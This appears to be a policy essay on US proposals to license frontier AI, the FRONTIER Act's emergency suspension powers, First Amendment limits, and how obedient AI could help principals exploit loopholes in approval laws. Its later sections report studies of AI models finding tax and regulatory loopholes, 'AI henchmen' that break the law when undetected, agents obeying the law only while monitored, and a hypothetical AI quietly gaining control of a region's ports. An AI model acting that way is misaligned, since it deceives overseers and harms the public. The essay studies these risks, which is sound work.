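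Anthropic published its proposal in June 2026, two days before the government restricted its models. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal covers biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the proposal to the FAA's testing of aircraft. It contrasts the proposal with OpenAI's, published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a release.

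### What the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop

The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the most fully drafted of these proposals. Accounts differ on how much power it gives the government. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", while Crowell & Moring highlight the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) supports both descriptions.

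Most of the bill is about disclosure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every developer of a covered model would publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or when releasing it. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that checks whether the company controls its risks well enough.

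The bill provides licences only for these verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the fault and the company had failed to fix it. This gives it some reason to be strict, but the bill also protects it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

A company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending figure, so one that spent $20 billion on a model but sold almost nothing would have to file only the basic reports. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own use could be in this position.

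The emergency power would cover every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether present or impending. The risk would have to be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to that harm by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

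The secretary could therefore stop a release before anyone was hurt, but only if the secretary learned of the danger in time. Nobody would have to decide that a model was safe before its release. A verifier that found an imminent risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. A smaller developer would have no verifier and could publish its report on the day of release.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to prove that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with new findings. Orders would normally extend to altered versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid an order by training a copy.

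The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under it, the administration could not have used that reason for its June letter to Anthropic, but a future administration could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act and left both texts unchanged, developers could argue that the FRONTIER Act overrode some shutdown orders issued under the other act.

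Most of the other duties carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue that ignored one for a year would owe at most $365 million, less than 1% of that revenue. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to ten times as much, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison.

### The bills after the November elections

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

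Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take around 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A total ban is therefore very unlikely before 2029, and even the FRONTIER Act needs support from both parties.

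That support may weaken. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Crowell & Moring report that another Democrat, Representative Ro Khanna, plans a stricter bill that would prohibit models that can improve themselves until certain safeguards are in place.

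### The case for mandatory vetting

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants to require models to pass a review before release. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, and that the government already uses private pressure and improvised orders to decide which models may be released. A law would replace this with a process that treated companies alike. He criticises the FRONTIER Act because it would not require anyone to consider, before a model's release, whether to block it.

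He also argues from precedent, saying that the government already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards. Medicines and reactors are better examples, but their regulators have a much better idea of which dangers to look for than an AI regulator would.

Sexton would let either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or licensed private verifiers do the checking, and he acknowledges drawbacks to both. A government office may be slow, and a president could misuse it. Private verifiers would depend on fees from the companies they check and would have more trouble getting classified information. Either system would need a stronger Center, and he asks for a budget of at least $100 million a year, enough to employ about 330 people instead of 50.

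The most common objection is that approval would slow innovation. Sexton concedes that developers release models every few months while the FDA can take years. But the delay would not grow from one model to the next if a company could work on its next model during each review. If it released a model every four months and each review took two months, the public would get every model two months late. The company would also get revenue and information from users later. Testing is cheap for now compared with training, whereas trials are a large part of the cost of medicines. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6, for example, used roughly $1 million of processor time.

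These replies are convincing only if reviews stay short. The FDA built up a backlog of e-cigarette applications, although AI companies are unlikely to apply for approval of millions of models. A delay can also leave people exposed to attacks that a better model would help them prevent. Sexton suggests giving models to trusted defenders of important systems first, which reduces this risk but lets officials choose who counts as trusted.

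Critics also say that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, it would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $200 million one. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its revenue tiers. An exemption works only while small companies cannot build dangerous models, and better training methods make that less certain. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, so protecting competition could make regulation harder.

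Political misuse is harder to dismiss after the events of June 2026. Defenders of a statute reply that officials already have this power without rules, and that written findings, deadlines and appeals would restrain them. The FRONTIER Act has all of these, but courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore suspend a company's model for 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable was unavailable, and let the order lapse before any judge considered the evidence. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, but the secretary would have to publish only final orders. A quick appeal to a judge during those 45 days would fix most of this problem.

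Finally, critics object that nobody can define the dangerous models precisely. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory (2024), tried to improve on a bare threshold by covering models trained with more than 10^26 calculations that were either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology, chemistry and hacking. But specialised models can be much smaller. The biology model Evo 2, released in 2025, used roughly a fiftieth of that amount. Dropping the threshold for dangerous subjects would cover such models, but also a great deal of ordinary university research. A regulator can narrow the definition as it learns more, but the law would start out either too wide or too narrow.

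### Whether the government may license speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Baltimore cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. It held that a licensing system for films must put the burden of proof on the censor, require the censor to decide quickly and ensure a prompt court ruling.

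Whether this applies to AI models depends on whether publishing one is speech. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour in 1999, finding that the rules gave officials too much discretion with too little supervision by courts. The full court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules, so the question stayed open. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

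A supporter of licensing would cite *Corley* to argue that the law targets what a model can do, such as break into computers, not any opinion it expresses. This argument is strong for a model that acts on its own, but weaker when the danger lies in information, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the government would then be judging the content of the answers. A court might also protect weights less than a program that people can read and discuss, because weights are mostly unreadable numbers.

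Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to accept at that stage of the case that answers from Character.AI's chatbots were protected speech.

A law would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge if it covered only defined physical dangers and left out information that is already public, as the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does. That bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, but its restriction on court review of provisional orders would be hard to defend if a judge treated a model as speech. China's test of whether a chatbot respects "core socialist values" would not survive in an American court.

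## Whether approval rules could bind people who act through AI

Most of the bills to license AI deal with models that might escape human control or help someone make a weapon. Obedient AI would be a problem for the law even if neither happened. People who wanted to get around a law used to need lawyers to find a gap, clerks to prepare the paperwork and agents to make the deals. All of them had to be paid, and some would refuse or tell somebody. A person with an obedient AI could search the whole law for gaps, file thousands of documents and do business through hundreds of companies without committing a forbidden act.

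When a law allows whatever it doesn't forbid, people can use any gap their AI finds. A law that forbids whatever officials haven't approved should hold up better, but people can still work around the limits of its scope, use its exemptions or mislead officials, and AI may make each of these easier.

### How well AI finds gaps

Bruce Schneier, an American computer security expert, treats loopholes as the legal equivalent of software flaws. In *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020), he wrote that using AI to find new loopholes was "still science fiction", though "not stupid science fiction".

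Five years later, an AI model found one. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models on 36 known American tax schemes, mostly from the tax authority's public list of abusive ones. The models received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal of each scheme, but not the scheme itself. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and seven of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

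One of o1-preview's working strategies appears to be new. The taxpayer takes the largest share in a fund, which makes two opposite bets, so one gains exactly what the other loses. The fund closes the losing bet and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. The other investors then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, so most of the gain goes to them when the fund closes the winning bet. Congress had written rules against paired bets, but the strategy avoids them by closing both bets in the same tax year.

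Checking such strategies is still expensive. Each known scheme took an expert at least nine hours to write up and verify, and many of these experts charge over $1,000 an hour. If an AI's proposal takes that long to check and about one in three works, a usable scheme would cost roughly $30,000, which is little for someone with a large tax bill.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, studied a more disruptive kind of gap, the legal zero-day. This is an undiscovered flaw in the law that does serious damage as soon as it comes to light, without needing a lawsuit, and takes weeks or months to repair. Their main example is a clause in Australia's constitution that had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 people realised how the clause interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority was at risk,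 and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

To test whether AI could find such flaws, lawyers planted them in real statutes on subjects such as food safety, copyright and data privacy. The best of six models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10%, though with the margin of error the true rate could be from zero to about 24%. The lawyers had cut the statutes to the relevant parts, which may have made the flaws easier to find than real ones. But each test had only one right answer, while someone searching a real legal system needs to find only one of what may be many flaws.

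A newer study, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), tested whether models could find loopholes that regulators later closed. The models searched old versions of real rules, on subjects such as securities trading, immigration and healthcare billing, for strategies that kept to the text and paid unusually well. Another model then judged whether each strategy used the loophole that a later amendment closed, and people checked its judgments. The models found such strategies, and safeguards did little to prevent this. The amendments show that the loopholes were real, although a model may have read about some of them during training.

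*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled to detect an inconsistency in the American tax code unless an expert guided it.

GPT-4o is an old model, however, and AI has improved quickly at legal work. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the later o3 earned several A+ grades. Finding a gap that nobody knows about is harder than answering exam questions, but AI can probably already find some usable gaps for a principal who supplies the relevant law and pays an expert to check the results.

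### Which ways around people have used

An approval law leaves five ways around it, and people have used different ones in different fields.

| Field | Falling outside the scope | Using an exemption | Shaping the evidence | Influencing the authority | Ignoring the law or moving abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychoactive drugs | Main route: new molecules | Interim approvals in New Zealand | Little, since nobody applied | Politicians ended New Zealand's approvals | Main route: dealers, the darknet and foreign makers |
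| New medicines | Products sold as supplements or foods | Off-label use | Gambles on drugs that probably do not work | Fee negotiations and priority vouchers | Little sign of it |
| Food ingredients, devices and compounded drugs | Supplements, which count as food | Main route: self-declared safety and equivalence | Experts chosen by the maker | Health department's decision on peptides | Pharmacies that kept copying drugs |
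| E-cigarettes | Synthetic nicotine | Cigarettes on sale before 2007 | Millions of applications | Appeals to the president | Main route: unauthorised disposables |
| Nuclear reactors | Lawsuit over the smallest reactors | Tests under the Department of Energy | The applicant's own analysis of accidents | Main route: deadlines, job cuts and a dismissal | Almost none by companies |
| Airliners | Almost none | Older rules for amended designs | Main route: incomplete account of MCAS | Lobbying for more delegation | Almost none |
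| AI models | Open-weight models in the United States | In-house models in China | Tests that developers run themselves | Private talks with officials | Too early to tell |

Much of the difference comes from the product. Drugs and e-cigarettes are small, cheap and easy to hide, so many sellers simply ignored the law. Nobody can hide an airliner or a reactor for long, so manufacturers had to deal with the authority. The problems there came from what manufacturers told the authority and how much pressure it was under.

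### The edge of the field and its exemptions

A principal trying to get around an approval law would have their AI concentrate on the scope clause and its definitions. One of the flaws Sadler and Sherburn planted was in the definitions of a technical law. The new wording still fitted the ordinary meaning of the terms, and even lawyers with some knowledge of the law would have seen nothing unusual in it. Only a reader who traced each definition through to the duties would have noticed that the law no longer covered conduct that most people would expect to be illegal. Someone helping to draft a real law could plant a similar flaw.

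Even when the German drug formulas left a gap, chemists had to make and ship a new molecule to use it. A new contract or company structure needs no laboratory, so an AI could work through thousands of variants in a day. The law's advantage is therefore probably weakest in fields that are mostly paperwork, such as finance.

AI would also make it easier to appear to qualify for an exemption. The FDA was able to point to repeated wording on Empower Pharmacy's orders, but an AI could write a different and plausible reason for every patient, and inspectors would have to question the prescribers instead of comparing the forms. Companies decide for themselves whether a food ingredient qualifies, and AI could write the scientific argument for them. AI would help much less with an exemption that depends on the authority's own decision, such as the FDA's list of drugs in shortage.

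### Cheaper evidence and more applications

In the screening formula for drug trials, a company with a useless drug expects to gain aR − C, where a is its chance of passing, R is the value of approval and C is the cost of the trial. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI to do many compliance tasks cheaply and autonomously, which could reduce the burden of regulation on innovation. But cheaper compliance would also lower C for companies with useless products.

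Suppose that C falls tenfold, from $50 million to $5 million, for a drug that would be worth $5 billion if approved. At the old C, a single strict trial that passes 0.5% of useless drugs would deter a company with a useless drug, because the company would expect to lose $25 million. At the new C, it would expect to gain $20 million. Requiring two successful trials would still deter the company, but its expected loss would shrink from $46.9 million to $1.9 million.

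To deter the same companies, the regulator would have to make its test ten times as strict, so good drugs would need larger trials too. If it cut the chance of passing a useless drug from 2.5% to 0.25% and still wanted to pass 80% of effective ones, a trial would need about 70% more patients.

Drug trials are unlikely to become that cheap, because they need real patients, whom AI cannot supply. The danger is greater where the evidence is mainly documents or computer tests, as it is for AI models. An authority could charge a fee to make up the difference, but a $45 million fee would keep out small companies with good products. New Zealand's fee for psychoactive products may already have helped to keep everyone out.

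When applications take less work to prepare, people also file more of them. It takes about 33 people to clear the 3,000 applications that makers of medical devices now file each year. If AI let those companies file ten times as many, the same reviewers would fall 27,000 behind every year. After three years, the backlog would be 81,000 applications, or 27 years of work. Even if AI made the reviewers five times as fast, they would still fall 15,000 behind each year.

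A product stays unlawful while its application waits, so a backlog alone does not let anything dangerous through. It hurts honest applicants first, and a company could even file useless applications to hold up its rivals. The public loses protection when the authority relaxes enforcement, as the FDA did when it stopped prioritising action against many e-cigarettes with pending applications. A fee for each product would prevent most floods of applications. At $100 each, the company that applied for about 4.5 million e-cigarette products would have owed $450 million.

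### Influence and lawbreaking

Stigler described an unequal contest between a few firms and the wider public, and AI could help both sides. Somebody who loses a dollar to a bad rule will not read it, but an AI assistant might find it and draft an objection for a few cents. A firm with $30 million at stake can spend far more, though. It could have AI draft amendments, respond to every consultation and prepare a lawsuit over every refusal. Officials have to read much of this, so a firm could wear an authority down without persuading anyone.

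People who simply break the law still need goods, customers and a way to get paid, and AI does not make a shelf of illegal e-cigarettes any harder to see. But they may need fewer accomplices, such as employees, who can refuse an order or go to the police. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals and will break the law for them when they expect to get away with it. A competent henchman would avoid crimes that are easy to detect and trace to its principal, so lawbreaking through AI would probably shift towards offences that are hard to detect, and an approval law can do little about those.

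### What authorities could do in return

Authorities can use AI too. In an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schneier pointed out that AI that finds flaws can help defenders, since a software company could use it to check its own code before release. Legislators could check a draft law in the same way. Sadler and Sherburn tested something similar by asking models to act as reviewers for the office that drafts Australia's statutes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their tax schemes with researchers at the tax authority but published only five.

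Prohibition by default makes this defence easier, because legislators can concentrate on the scope clause and the exemptions. Speed is the larger problem. In *New Book*, a post about his book *A Hacker's Mind*, Schneier argued that society's ways of dealing with loopholes were developed when only humans looked for them, and would fail against an AI that found dozens or hundreds. Germany took 11 months to close one gap in its drug formula. *can we rely on law*, a LessWrong post, also warns that legal remedies may be too slow, though the post is optimistic overall. A minister with the power to amend a scope clause by order could act within days, but would then control how far the law extends.

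AI reviewers can also be too lenient. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered each tax scheme so that it could not work, then asked newer models whether it was at least arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36. Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and o3 accepted 12. An authority that relied on such a reviewer would approve many bad applications.

Authorities can also count scarce inputs. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the specialised chips used to run advanced AI are detectable and come from a concentrated supply chain. They suggest designing chips that would run only certified agents. By counting chips, an authority could learn who has a lot of AI but not what they use it for, and the count would become less informative as the same work came to need fewer chips.

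Physical assets are better to count than contracts, because an AI can write large numbers of contracts overnight but cannot add a berth to a harbour. A law about who controls the berths can work however cleverly the contracts are written, provided that officials can see who is in control.

An authority can also refuse whatever it does not understand, as New Zealand's law on psychoactive products requires. Under such a rule, a company gains nothing by overwhelming reviewers with complicated documents. The authority could also limit the length of applications.

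However, the rule does not stop reviewers from approving an application they wrongly think they understand. The FAA made this mistake when it approved the 737 MAX, and AI may become very good at writing applications that mislead reviewers in this way. Routinely refusing applications also blocks useful inventions, since new things are the hardest to understand. Politicians may not tolerate this for long, and courts may want better reasons for refusals.

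### A firm that wants the ports

Licensing could apply to the AI, to the person or company it acts for, or to particular acts. An invented example shows how much each would cover. A region has six ports, each run by a company worth $300 million. Nobody may own 25% or more of a port company without a ministry's approval. A shipping firm tells its AI to gain control of the region's ports by lawful means.

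The AI buys 24% of each company for a total of $432 million. It leases most of the land and warehouses beside the docks, and signs exclusive contracts with the tug operators, the crane mechanics and the larger trucking firms. It also hires the most experienced harbour managers and lends money to two of the port companies when they run short of cash. After three years, no ship can unload anywhere in the region unless the firm cooperates. In a real country, competition law might catch some of this, though often only afterwards.

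| What the AI does | Does a licence for the AI catch it? | Does a licence for the firm catch it? | Does approval of particular acts catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 24% of each port company | No | Yes, if port shareholders need a licence | No, the limit is 25% |
| Raises one stake to 30% | No | Yes, if port shareholders need a licence | Yes |
| Leases land and warehouses | No | Only if the licence limits leases | No |
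| Signs contracts with tug operators, mechanics and truckers | No | Only if the firm must report its contracts | No |
| Hires harbour managers | No | Only if the licence limits hiring | No |
| Lends money to port companies | No | Only if the firm must report its loans | No |

A licence for the AI would usually depend on tests that an authority ran before anyone gave the model this instruction. A test for help with weapons or hacking would not detect a problem, because the model only drafts contracts and buys shares, as it does for many other customers. The authority could forbid customers to use the model to gain control of essential services, but it would then have to monitor what everyone asked the model to do, and the firm could still divide the job between several models.

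A licence for the firm works better because it lets the ministry look at everything the firm does. The ministry could make every large port shareholder report its loans, contracts and subsidiaries, and withdraw the licence of any that was gaining too much power. But a company that owns no port shares would not need a licence. If the AI signed the contracts first and bought the shares last, the ministry would learn of the plan only when it was nearly complete.

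Approval of particular acts covers only the purchase that takes a stake above the limit. If the ministry lowered the limit to 10%, the AI would buy 9% and rely more on contracts. If the ministry required approval for the contracts too, ordinary businesses would also need it. Suppose that businesses in the region sign two million port-related contracts a year, and that the firm's AI is behind 2,000 of them. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 185 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers were right 99% of the time, they would block 1,980 of the firm's contracts and about 20,000 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven refusals would be mistakes.

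Real reviewers would probably do much worse, because a contract to service cranes looks the same whoever is behind it and does harm only in combination with the other contracts.

### How far prohibition by default can extend

The legislature could instead require approval for the result. For example, it could forbid anyone to gain, without the ministry's consent, the power to close more than one of the ports. This would cover power gained through shares, leases, loans or any method that an AI had yet to invent. The ministry could see the ports and ask who was able to stop a ship from unloading. Hardly any business would come near the limit, so nearly everyone could still sign contracts without permission.

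Such a rule would still be hard to apply, because power over a port is a matter of degree and the firm would deny having it. Several principals could also each hold part of it. Takeover law commonly treats investors as a single investor if they have agreed to act together, but AI agents with similar goals might coordinate without an agreement between the people they work for.

A law could also forbid schemes because of their purpose, as some tax laws do. Obedient AI might make such laws easier to enforce, since an instruction to gain control of the ports could leave a written record of the firm's purpose. But a careful firm would give a vaguer instruction, such as to raise profits. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports that Schneier worries less about people who tell an AI to find loopholes than about an AI that uses one by accident. A firm could therefore gain control of the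 ports without anybody planning it, and a law about purpose would probably not apply.

A rule about results also has to list them, and that list could be incomplete too. Legislators would probably think of ports, power grids, water and banks, but could overlook the only company that trains crane operators. Still, this list would be much easier to keep up to date than a list of schemes, because a country has far fewer vital services than there are ways to gain control of them.

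To leave no gaps, a legislature would have to require approval for everything people do through AI. Once people used AI for most of their paperwork, they would need permission for everyday tasks. If 50 million people each had an AI do ten things a day, the authority would face 500 million decisions a day. An automatic reviewer that was wrong about one harmless act in a thousand would block about 500,000 of them daily. Whoever controlled the reviewer could also stop almost anyone from doing almost anything, which would give people a strong incentive to take control of it.

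Laws can therefore probably forbid by default a list of dangerous results that officials can observe, but not conduct in general. Outside that list, people who act through AI would keep the freedom Bhagwan had when he landed on the beach, to do what no law forbids, and AI would make them much better at using it.

### When the state is the principal

A licensing authority gets its power from the state, so if a government gives orders to obedient AI, no licensing body has authority over that government. The government can also exempt itself from licensing, as the American government has done for military reactors.

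Governments face another kind of prohibition by default. O'Keefe and colleagues describe it as a basic premise of American government that officials act legitimately only under powers the law gives them. Megarry did not apply such a principle to telephone tapping in 1979. Even where the principle holds, it depends heavily on officials who refuse unlawful orders, out of conscience or fear of prosecution. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them might refuse, but obedient AI would remove that obstacle.

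O'Keefe and colleagues also give an example of how AI could weaken the remedies for abuse. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine of a prisoner who was rude to a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the AI, because the law allows such suits only against a "person". In their example the state is immune from being sued directly and the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note, so nobody would have to compensate the prisoner.

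### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should be loyal to their principals but refuse orders to break the law. In the highest-stakes settings, especially government, anyone wanting to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. This would amount to prior approval for the government's own AI. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure about private companies, because requiring approval for every agent could seriously harm innovation and personal liberty. A lighter rule could require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

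For government agents, somebody still has to decide what the law means. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject them. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every agent at once, and suggest sending such disputes to randomly chosen panels of judges.

Current models are far from meeting the standard. In a test reported by SecurityBrief UK, with ten scenarios based on European data protection law and the EU's AI Act, Claude Opus 4.7 did best. It kept to the law about 54% of the time, compared with about 38% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten scenarios cannot show how often agents break the law in ordinary use. But *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a post about the same tests, found that telling the agents to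 comply helped but did not make them reliable. Models can also behave differently when tested, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns that an agent might follow the law only while it believes someone is monitoring it.

An agent that never broke the law could still have gained control of the ports, since the firm asked only for lawful means. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that following the law is always enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers agents that follow the wording of a rule but ignore its purpose. It suggests designing agents to accept the law as a guide to conduct, rather than merely to avoid penalties.

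That would make loopholes less useful, but it would also take away some of the principal's freedom. The workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues reported on in 2026 raised the question of whether a law-following agent should follow a law's text or its purpose. An agent that followed the text would use any gap it found, while one that followed the purpose would refuse some lawful orders because of its own view of what legislators had wanted. The House of Lords declined to restrict Bhagwan on the basis of a law's purpose, and people would have good reason to object if a company's software restricted them that way.

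A government can also get around a law-following agent by changing the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that AI agents may come to produce and enforce laws as well as obey them. A government with a loyal legislative majority could pass an AI-drafted statute permitting whatever its agents had refused to do. The agents would then carry out the order unless a constitution and independent courts blocked the statute.
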